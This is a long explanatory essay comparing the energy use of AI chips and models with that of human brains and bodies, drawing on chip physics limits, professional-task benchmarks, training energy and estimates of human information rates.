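In September 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reported on tests of Rubin by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. At 170 tokens per second, about 25 times the speed of speech, Rubin processed up to 67 times as many tokens per dollar as its predecessor, GB300. Yet SemiAnalysis estimated that Rubin would earn only 39 per cent more revenue per gigawatt than GB300 in its best configuration. The 67-fold gain is possible mainly because GB300 performs badly at high speeds. The same caution applies to NVIDIA's own figure of up to 30 times as much work per megawatt on coding tasks, reported by Koparkar (2026) in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

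Speech is a rough measure of thinking speed, because people can think without speaking and models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. At 170 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about a minute, so a person who already knows the answer will respond sooner.

To run 10^7 times as fast as speech, the 100-gigabyte model would have to produce 67 million tokens per second and read its weights once for each, which would take the memory bandwidth of about 350,000 Rubin GPUs. It would have 15 billionths of a second for each token, in which light travels 4.5 metres. If the model has 100 layers and needs 300 exchanges per token, light could travel only 1.5 centimetres between exchanges, so the model could not run at this speed on chips spread across a data centre.

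A machine can exceed a person by much more in total output than in speed. In the model of Davies and colleagues, 128 chips serving as many users of Llama 405B as possible produce 337,000 tokens per second, as much as 50,000 people talking. Each user gets only 28 tokens per second, about four times the speed of speech. Bostrom's ratio is less misleading for work that splits into many independent pieces, but the gain then comes from the number of chips rather than their clock speed.

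### How much more efficient chips can get

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the energy of one operation from about 100 joules in the computers of the 1940s to picojoules in modern AI chips, an improvement of more than 12 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how much further this can go with CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the transistor technology in nearly all present chips. They add the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

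energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost when one transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. They assume that each switch also charges one wire of length L. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, or the charge each metre stores per volt, and V is the voltage.

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
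| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wire (C) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre |
| Length of each wire (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and estimated that efficiency could improve 207-fold. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so improvements from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold are plausible.

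The energy used depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the same wires at 0.1 volts would use 49 times less energy. But at such low voltages a transistor's on and off states hardly differ, and it leaks current. Ho and colleagues cite other researchers who think 0.5 volts is the practical minimum. In 2022 the industry forecast 0.6 volts, with the spacing of transistors shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If that forecast is right, chips will not reach the upper part of the range for a long time.

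Rubin has used little of the estimated headroom. It performs 14 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about 340 times fewer than the limit. The gap is larger than the estimated 207-fold partly because Rubin's figure covers a whole data centre, and partly because 4-bit numbers cut the energy per operation by a factor of nine in practice, while Ho and colleagues assumed 16. At Epoch AI's trend of 40 per cent a year, chips would need about 17 years to improve 340-fold.

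Some newer estimates allow less improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation. But Rubin already uses about 71 femtojoules at 4 bits, so that floor can only apply to more precise arithmetic. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules for technologies that would replace digital CMOS. Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS itself is below that entire range.

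A larger problem is that their limit covers only arithmetic and the short wires around it. At 0.2 femtojoules per operation, a chip with today's memory would have to use each 4-bit weight nearly 30,000 times per fetch before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetch. Few services could fill a batch that large. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that future gains will come more from moving less data than from faster arithmetic. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

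Ma and Patterson recommend putting processors very close to the memory but on separate chips, which would provide two to five times as much bandwidth per watt. Processors inside the memory chips could provide five to ten times as much, but programmers would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data. Both gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of 340.

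The limit also assumes that chips lose the energy of every switch as heat, so reversible computing could in principle go beyond it. The limit on efficiency is only a weak limit on cost. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so cheaper chips would have saved far more money than more efficient ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that uses the CMOS limit, allows for 100,000 times as much computing per dollar as the H100 provides. It also assumes that electricity will become ten times cheaper and that a chip will last ten years.

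### Heat per square centimetre

Almost all the energy a chip uses turns into heat within a few square centimetres. The H100 uses up to 700 watts and has an area of 8.14 square centimetres, so it produces up to about 86 watts per square centimetre. Rubin has two main pieces of silicon, each about as large as a chip factory can print. If their combined area is 17 square centimetres, AgentWiki's power figures give roughly 105 to 135 watts per square centimetre. That range is probably a little high, because some of the heat comes from the memory. If the brain lost its 20 watts evenly through its outer surface, it would give off less than 0.04 watts per square centimetre.

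Rubin is NVIDIA's first AI system to rely entirely on liquid cooling, according to Shrivastava's *What is Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI computing system*. The liquid can enter at 45 °C, warm enough that outside air can cool it back to that temperature in most climates.

Laboratories have removed heat at much higher rates. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease, at Stanford University, cut narrow water channels into the back of a piece of silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre, with a temperature rise of 71 °C. In 2020 a group in Lausanne built the channels into the chip along with its circuits and removed more than 1,700 watts per square centimetre. Cooling is expensive and can fail, but water could cool a flat chip that produced several times as much heat as Rubin does.

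Stacking memory and processors on top of each other would shorten the wires between them but make the chips harder to cool. Ten layers that each produce 100 watts per square centimetre would have to lose 1,000 watts through each square centimetre of the stack's surface. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processors in such a stack at a low speed and voltage, which would do little to slow token generation because memory is the bottleneck there. Similarly, the brain's parts are slow and produce so little heat that it can pack them in three dimensions and keep every weight next to where it's used.

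### Brain-like and analogue chips

Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement by keeping memory and processing together and leaving their units idle until a signal arrives. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, describes products that already work. In an event camera, for example, each pixel sends a signal only when the light on it changes, so a still scene takes very little power. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors. Riaz expects such chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

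Analogue chips go further by using physical effects to do the arithmetic. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. A grid of resistors can therefore store a network's weights as conductances, multiply the inputs by them and add the results, all without moving the weights. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues more generally for chips that use such physical effects instead of suppressing them.

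Noise limits the precision of an analogue chip, just as it limits a synapse. By Cannell's reasoning about synapses, an analogue multiplication with 8 bits of precision takes about 65,000 charge carriers. With 4 bits it takes only about 256, so the trend towards less precise numbers makes analogue chips more attractive. But the rest of the computer is digital, and converting signals between analogue and digital takes energy, which can cancel much of the saving. Olin-Ammentorp lists avoiding these conversions as one of the main opportunities for brain-inspired hardware.

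Batching also makes it harder for these chips to compete in a data centre. Their main advantage is that they don't move weights, but a GPU that processes a hundred requests in a batch has already cut the weight movement per request a hundredfold. A robot or a hearing aid has only one user and a small battery, so the brain's way of computing should be much more useful there.

### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

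Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about present hardware in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They calculate the power that an ASI would need with one equation:

power of the ASI = power of a brain × f × G × s

The estimate multiplies the brain's power consumption, 12 watts, by three factors. The factor f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, taken as 2.7 × 10^13. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the ASI has to match, taken as 8 billion. The last factor, s, is how far the ASI has to surpass them, taken as 3 because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. The ASI would then need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, or 2 per cent of the sun's total output. To surpass a single person by the same factor, it would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United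 States.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan based on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. The project's supercomputer used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it at the same slow pace would take 2.7 gigawatts, or 2.25 × 10^8 times the brain's 12 watts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, which raises the ratio to about 7 × 10^12. The published f is four times higher, for reasons that aren't clear from their figures.

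A factor of four hardly matters here, because the method measures how hard it is to simulate a brain, and an AI doesn't have to simulate one. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they argue that it must carry out the same amount of computation, just as a car and an ox need the same energy to pull the same cart. But the amount of computation a task takes depends on how it is done. A supercomputer can add 2 and 2 almost instantly, but it would take a very long time to do so by simulating every electron in a pocket calculator.

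Their simulation would need about 4 × 10^23 operations per second to run a human brain in real time. Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that matching the brain's abilities would take more than 10^21. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits. The largest sites use slightly less than a gigawatt. The same computing capacity would have needed about 19 gigawatts at the efficiency of Frontier, the supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan cite.

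The record of AI since 2023 also counts against their value of f. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. This is about a ten-thousandth of the power the equation requires to match one person. Yet with that power, AI systems were holding conversations with huge numbers of people and writing working software.

Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this as a refutation. They do not count written text or other limited skills as evidence of human-level intelligence, and require the highest human abilities, including acting and adapting independently. But they do not separately estimate the power these abilities need. Their figure comes from the brain simulation, so it still has the same problem.

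We can put more realistic values of f into the same equation. If one multiply-and-add is worth one synaptic operation, Rubin's efficiency makes f between 0.5 and 5. If each synaptic operation takes 100 arithmetic operations, f is between 25 and 250. With 20 watts for the brain, the results are:

| Assumption | Three times one brain | Three times all of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, with 12 watts per brain | 970 terawatts | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
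| One multiply-and-add per synaptic operation | 30 to 300 watts | 0.24 to 2.4 terawatts |
| 100 operations per synaptic operation | 1.5 to 15 kilowatts | 12 to 120 terawatts |

These are minimum figures, since they use Rubin's peak rate, but even if matching one brain took a hundred times more power, it would need at most 1.5 megawatts. So energy doesn't prevent a machine from surpassing one person, or a few thousand people. Matching everybody at once would take at least eight times the AI capacity of late 2025, and possibly far more electricity than the world produces. But an ASI probably wouldn't need to do this, because much of what eight billion brains do is see, walk and solve the same problems as their neighbours.

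Electricity supply will probably restrict the growth of AI well before chips reach the CMOS limit. Epoch AI finds that the record for the power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while chips become only 40 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, capacity would grow from one gigawatt to one terawatt in about eight years, and a one-terawatt site would need most of the generating capacity the United States had in 2022. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

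## The energy people and AI use for the same work

A direct way to test whether a brain or a machine is more efficient at a particular job is to compare the energy each uses to produce the same piece of work, such as a paragraph or an accountant's report. Operations per joule can't show which is more efficient, because the two may need very different numbers of operations to do the job.

### Energy per word

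Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a speaker's 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word at 200 words a minute, 12 at 100 words a minute and 4 at 300. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA GPUs, counting two tokens as one word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

That result depends on batching many requests together. Estimates for whole commercial services are closer to the brain's 6 joules. *TokWatt*, an open database of published estimates (Bahi, 2026), lists 0.34 watt-hours for a short chatbot answer. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so if the answer is 250 to 500 tokens long, it takes 5 to 10 joules per word. The database's estimate for coding agents, which write and test software on their own, is about 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, or 14 joules per word.

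A speaker's brain also handles vision, balance and breathing. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy for these processes in the total because they aren't optional. That is fair if we want to know how much energy it takes to keep a speaker alive and talking. But if we count only the extra watt that a brain uses when it works on a task, a spoken word takes 0.3 joules, and the chatbot uses 16 to 33 times as much.

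Words are also a poor measure of work. People can think without language, as Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges, and 200 words of small talk take much less thought than 200 words of a contract. An author who writes 500 careful words in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word, 24 times as much as a speaker. For a fair comparison, we need tasks where somebody has checked that the machine's work is as good as the person's.

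### Professional tasks

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy that AI used on 220 tasks from GDPval, a set of professional assignments that OpenAI published in 2025. There are five tasks for each of 44 occupations. One is to prepare a profit-and-loss account for a music tour, and others involve travel itineraries or factory schedules. Each task comes with a human expert's finished work and a record of how long the expert took.

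The team ran five models on its own hardware, each with a terminal and a file editor. The models worked on 20 tasks at a time. Software recorded the power of the GPUs, processors and memory five times a second until the last task in the batch ended, so the totals include time spent waiting. At each moment, the team divided the power equally among the tasks still running. The totals leave out cooling and the rest of the data centre.

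Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the results. It received the expert's work and the machine's work without labels and chose the better one or declared a tie. A win or a tie for the machine counted as a success, and a loss counted as nothing, even if the work had some use. Human experts reviewed 32 of these decisions and agreed with 23, or 72 per cent. With such a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 per cent. But human judges often disagree with each other too, and Zeinali and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 65 per cent between them on a related kind of task.

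GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced the most valuable work of the five. It used 0.430 million joules (119 watt-hours) per task, enough to run a 20-watt brain for six hours. Experts took a median of 2.34 hours to complete a GDPval task, and a brain uses 47 watt-hours in that time. The model therefore used about two and a half times as much energy per attempt as the brain.

GLM 5.2 also failed more often, succeeding on 128 of the 220 tasks, or 58 per cent. Including the failed attempts, each success took 119 ÷ 0.58 = 206 watt-hours. Experts had spent about 3.2 hours on average on the tasks where it succeeded (weighting the occupations by their economic size, as the team did). Their brains would have used 64 watt-hours in that time, less than a third of the machine's energy. Their whole bodies, at 100 watts, would have used 320 watt-hours, about one and a half times as much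 as the machine. GLM 5.2's successful attempts took 22 minutes on average, making it about nine times as fast as the experts.

Treating every loss as a failure is harsh, though. If two equally good accountants did the same task and ties weren't allowed, each would lose half the time, but that wouldn't make half their work worthless. Energy per attempt may therefore be a fairer measure of the machine than energy per success.

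The energy needed also varies widely between models and between chips. In the table below, the hours saved are the expert's time minus the machine's, averaged over all attempts, with failures counted as zero. An hour of an expert's work uses 20 watt-hours for the brain alone and 100 for the whole body.

| Model and hardware | Watt-hours per task | Expert hours saved per task | Watt-hours per hour saved |
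|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, eight H200 GPUs | 119 | 1.64 | 73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, eight H100 GPUs | 143 | 1.25 | 114 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one H100 GPU | 44 | 1.15 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, eight H100 GPUs | 38 | 0.87 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, eight H100 GPUs | 29 | 0.85 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H100 GPUs | 27 | 1.05 | 26 |

For each hour of human work they replaced, all of these systems used more energy than a human brain, and all but one used less than a whole human body. Gemma 4 31B used nearly as little energy as the brain, but did only 56 per cent as much valuable work as GLM 5.2.

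Qwen3.6-27B finished in 22 per cent less time on eight GPUs than on one, but it used more than three times as much energy because all eight drew power while they exchanged data or waited for other software. The type of chip also mattered. On a single NVIDIA B200, the model used 24 watt-hours per hour saved, compared with 220 on a single AMD MI350X.

Retrying failed tasks is an inefficient way to improve the success rate. When the team ran GLM 5.2 four times on every task and counted the best result, the value of the successful work rose by 26 per cent, but energy use roughly quadrupled. A system that stopped after its first success would use less energy, but it would need a way to recognise success.

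Many experts now use AI, so the team also collected work from experts helped by Claude models. These experts took about 23 per cent less time on average than those without AI, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only half as often. Compared with the AI-assisted experts, GLM 5.2 used 207 watt-hours for each hour it saved, twice what a human body uses in an hour. This comparison is somewhat skewed against GLM 5.2 because it excludes the energy used by the experts' AI assistants.

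The differences between occupations are larger still. GLM 5.2 used about 11 watt-hours per hour saved on the tasks of general managers, roughly half of what a brain would use, and about 1,500 on those of office supervisors. Each occupation had only five tasks, so one or two failures can change its figure completely, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for the occupation. But a single average for "professional work" clearly hides a lot of variation.

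Mathematics problems show a similar spread. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models that scored above 80 per cent on the AIME, an American contest for school students, used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. A student who solves 10 of the 15 problems in the three hours allowed uses 6 watt-hours of brain energy per correct answer, which is more than the most efficient of these systems use and much less than the least efficient.

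Some of that waste is easy to avoid. Of the 82 combinations of model and settings in the main comparison, 61 used more energy than an alternative that scored at least as well, typically about three to five times as much. Token counts are not a reliable guide to energy use, because in about a fifth of all pairs the model that writes more tokens uses less energy.

### Chat answers and coding agents

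The models that Zeinali and colleagues tested have public weights, so anyone with the hardware can measure their energy use. But most people use commercial services, whose owners publish very little about energy. Bahi collected 134 estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to include the energy used by the whole server and by cooling the building. The reference value for each task is the median of the estimates that best fit that task.

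| Task | Watt-hours (range) | A 20-watt brain could run for | A 100-watt body could run for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds | 7 estimates from 5 sources |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 (1.1 to 34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 estimates, 9 from one study |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 (60 to 290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 estimate |

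The evidence is best for short answers. Five independent estimates for the standard versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours per answer. A person typing a 200-word reply at 40 words a minute would take five minutes and use 1.7 watt-hours of brain energy, about five times as much as the chatbot.

The figure for coding agents is much less reliable. An agent calls its model many times, and each time the model has to process the growing record of what the agent has done so far. Much of that record is already in the key-value cache, but no provider discloses how much energy it takes to read it back, so estimates vary widely. Two analysts who worked from logs of their own coding sessions estimated 41 and 600 watt-hours per session. The reference value, 321 watt-hours, is the midpoint of the two.

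Still, 150 watt-hours for a coding task is close to the 119 that GLM 5.2 used for a professional task. Whether the agent uses less energy than a programmer's brain depends on how long the job would take the programmer. The brain would use 40 watt-hours over two hours, about a quarter as much as the agent, and 320 over two eight-hour days, about twice as much.

These figures can go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. That drop is larger than most of the differences between people and machines in these comparisons.

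### How the accounting boundary changes the winner

According to Google, a median Gemini prompt uses 0.10 watt-hours if you count only the active AI chips, and 0.24 watt-hours if you also count the rest of the server, idle machines and the building's overhead. The choice of what to count matters even more for people, because the power attributed to a person can range from one extra watt in the brain to several kilowatts for their whole way of life.

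For each success on the professional tasks, GLM 5.2's chips used 206 watt-hours and the experts worked for 3.2 hours. Bahi's allowance of 13 per cent for cooling and power conversion raises the machine's total to 233 watt-hours.

Developing the model took energy too. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is nearly twice Bahi's 0.34, which leaves development out. The estimates use different methods, but they suggest that development adds almost as much energy as answering. If including development doubles the energy figure for GLM 5.2, each success takes 466 watt-hours.

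For people, the widest boundary includes all the energy a person's life requires. Epoch AI's figures for US energy use and population work out to 9.2 kilowatts per person. *Per-task energy and water demands of artificial intelligence inference* adds up the energy uses of one working American and gets 6.7 kilowatts, including 1,200 watts for the food system and about 1,550 for flying. It then assigns the whole week's energy to 40 hours of work, which raises the rate to 28 kilowatts.

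The table shows the gain in energy efficiency, which is the energy the expert uses divided by the energy the machine uses. The machine is more efficient wherever the number is above 1.

| Energy counted for the expert | Machine: chips (206 Wh) | Machine: data centre (233 Wh) | Machine: data centre and development (466 Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, increase above rest (3.2 Wh) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
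| Whole brain (64 Wh) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Whole body (320 Wh) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Food system (3.8 kWh) | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| All energy use (29 kWh) | 140 | 130 | 63 |
| All energy use, assigned to working hours (90 kWh) | 430 | 380 | 190 |

The same work by the same model gives gains from about 0.01 to more than 400, depending on the accounting method. This range is over four orders of magnitude, so accounting alone can change a result by as much as Son's factor of 10,000.

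Some of these combinations are hard to defend. If we count a person's flights and central heating, we should also count those of the engineers who built the model. People don't stop eating or heating their homes when a machine takes over a task, so to measure how much extra energy the world uses when AI does a job, we should count almost nothing for the person and everything for the machine. On that basis, AI nearly always uses more energy, unless it replaces something like a car journey to a meeting.

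To compare efficiency, it makes more sense to match the brain with the chips and the body with the data centre, since the body and the data centre supply and cool the parts that do the computing. The gain is 0.3 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. The second figure could easily fall below 1, because Bahi's 13 per cent allowance may be too small. For its estimate of xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied the power of the GPUs by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for the building. If GPUs used nearly all the energy measured for GLM 5.2, these factors would raise the total to about 500 watt-hours and lower the gain to 0.6.

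Food and electricity also differ in how much energy it takes to supply them. The American food system uses 1,200 watts per person, or 12 joules for each joule that a 100-watt body burns. A gas power station burns roughly two joules of fuel for each joule of electricity. If we count the fuel on both sides, the expert uses 3.8 kilowatt-hours and the data centre uses about 0.47, or about an eighth as much. This is probably the best case for the machine unless we also count energy the expert uses outside work, such as on holidays.

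Studies of carbon emissions disagree in a similar way. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* reports that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than human writers per page of text. But *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier work on software development in which language models probably emitted about ten times more than people working by hand. The tasks are different, but ratios in the hundreds are hard to reach unless the human figure includes much more than the emissions from a person's body while working.

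### The energy cost of learning

An expert who does a task in three hours has already used energy over decades of learning, just as a model has used energy in training. Over 25 years, a 100-watt body uses about 22 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Training a leading AI model takes far more energy than a person gets from food while growing up. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 50 gigawatt-hours, as NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load* reports. That equals the food energy of about 2,300 people from birth to the age of 25. Epoch AI estimates 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which equals the food energy of about 14,000 people. The estimate starts from 246 million H100 GPU-hours at 700 watts per GPU, adds the other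 hardware and the cooling, and assumes that actual power averages three quarters of the peak. The number of GPU-hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements about the training were vague. Later models have probably needed more energy, since the power required to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at the three companies with available figures. If the same was true of Grok 4, developing it took at least 1,240 gigawatt-hours, the energy equivalent of about 57,000 people.

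Part of the difference in energy comes from the amount of computing. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, as Carlsmith thought plausible, performs about 8 × 10^23 in 25 years. The brain alone uses 4.4 megawatt-hours in that time, and Grok 4's final run used about 70,000 times as much. By these estimates, the training used about 630 times as many operations and about 110 times as much energy for each one. Better chips could reduce the energy per operation, but reducing the number of operations would require a better way of learning.

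At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the energy used to train AI models. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time (Fortune, 2026). Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

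Altman's statement about the energy it takes to raise a person is true, but training a leading AI model takes far more. A human body running at 100 watts uses only about 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, and Grok 4's final training run used as much energy as 18,000 people would in that time. Even if we count all the energy an American uses, at 9.2 kilowatts, the run used as much as about 190 people growing up to the age of 20.

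The comparison looks better for AI if we divide the energy used for learning by the work that follows. Each new accountant has to learn accounting from the beginning, but a company can copy a trained model to any number of chips. Once the copies do the work of more than 57,000 people, the model's learning has used less energy per worker than a person's, even counting all its development. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. Divided among that many people, 1,240 gigawatt-hours would be 1.2 kilowatt-hours each, about what a human body uses in half a day. However, a company that replaces its model every year has to use that energy again each time, while a person's education can last a whole career.

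The energy used in an expert's upbringing can be divided in the same way. Spread over a 40-year career of 1,900 hours a year, the 22 megawatt-hours come to about 290 watt-hours per hour of work, nearly three times what the body uses in that hour. For the GDPval tasks, this would add about 930 watt-hours to the experts' 320. With learning included on both sides, the experts use about 1,250 watt-hours per task and GLM 5.2 about 466, a gain of 2.7. But this counts all the energy of growing up as job training, although children would need food even if they never went on to work.

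Altman also pointed out that people today wouldn't exist without their ancestors. If the energy of human evolution is counted for that reason, it would have to be counted for both people and AI, because language models learned from text that people wrote and so depend on those ancestors too.

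## Why machines gain more in arithmetic than in perception

An AI model and a person use similar amounts of energy on a typical office task. A chip uses about a hundred trillion times less energy than a brain to multiply two numbers. In recognising an object in a photograph, the machine's advantage is far smaller, and some systems use more energy than the brain does.

### One multiplication

If a person takes a minute to multiply 4,738 by 6,295 with pencil and paper, their 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that time. Based on Olin-Ammentorp's figures for synapses and firing rates, it also performs between 4 × 10^15 and 4 × 10^16 synaptic operations.

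A chip needs only one multiplication, and NVIDIA's H100 uses about 3 picojoules for a 16-bit multiply-and-add, including its share of the data centre's energy use. The 16-bit format is accurate to only three or four digits, so an exact product needs a larger circuit, for which 10 picojoules is a generous allowance. Dividing the person's 1,200 joules by 10^-11 joules gives a gain of about 10^14.

The gain is still 10^10 under a stricter comparison. If we count only the extra watt that a brain uses when it works on a task, the multiplication takes 60 joules. If we also include the energy the chip needs to fetch both numbers from memory and store the result, the chip uses about 4 nanojoules, 400 times as much as before.

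The brain uses so much energy to multiply two four-digit numbers because it has no circuit that does this directly. A person has to split the job into steps the brain can handle. Long multiplication takes 16 single-digit products, such as 7 × 5, and around 25 small additions, or about 40 steps at 1.5 seconds each. During each step the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations, most of which have nothing to do with the calculation. They keep the person upright, follow the pencil and monitor background sounds. A chip's multiplier works on all the digits at nearly the same time and has no parts for anything else.

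The steps also have to pass through working memory, the very small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that it holds seven items, give or take two. The two factors have eight digits between them, and the four rows of partial results can have 20 more. Most people therefore need paper to store the digits, but they have to look each one up again when they need it.

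In a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell concedes that the case that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers is "quite strong", with possible exceptions such as the mathematician John von Neumann. Such exceptions make little difference, because someone who did the multiplication in one second rather than a minute would reduce the machine's gain by a factor of only 60.

### Ten bits per second

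People are slow at many other deliberate tasks. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

To measure the rate for a task, they ask how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do in the next second. If the possible actions have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy:

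H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ...)

Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits. Zheng and Meister then subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the task and everything that had happened so far. If a person makes no mistakes, there is no remaining uncertainty to subtract, so the rate is the entropy of the correct actions.

A very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

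Slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, players study a scrambled cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder memorized the cube in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second, with hardly any movement.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
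| Memorising random binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | 5 |
| Placing pieces in Tetris (top players) | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Naming objects in a picture shown for half a second | 30 to 50 |

Zheng and Meister start their analysis of the senses with the cones, the eye cells we use in daylight. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for noisy channels gives each cone a capacity of 20 × log2(100²), or about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye therefore have a combined capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second, about 10^8 times the rate of behaviour.

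That ratio depends on where one measures. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, at 100 million bits per second or less. *The restless brain* puts it at only a million, with about 10,000 bits per second reaching the input layer of the visual cortex and 100 or less reaching conscious awareness. So the brain discards nearly all the information, but the factor from the optic nerve onwards could be 10 million or only 10,000.

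The figure of 10 has drawn more criticism. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. This objection is sound. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes precise control of many muscles, but the measure counts only the choice of turn, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*.

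The rate also depends on what counts as a separate action. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second when counted by its sounds and about 13 when counted by its words. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about loose uses of it in other fields. Zheng and Meister answer that specifying the task determines what to count. In typing, for example, a keystroke that comes a thousandth of a second late does not count as a different action, because it produces the same letter.

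The estimate seems right for deliberate choices. Sauerbrei agreed that very little information flows through conscious tasks and called that part of the argument "pretty airtight". So the estimate is a reasonable limit on how quickly a person can make decisions or pass on facts, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the brain does. Recovering from a stumble, for example, takes a lot of computing but almost no decisions.

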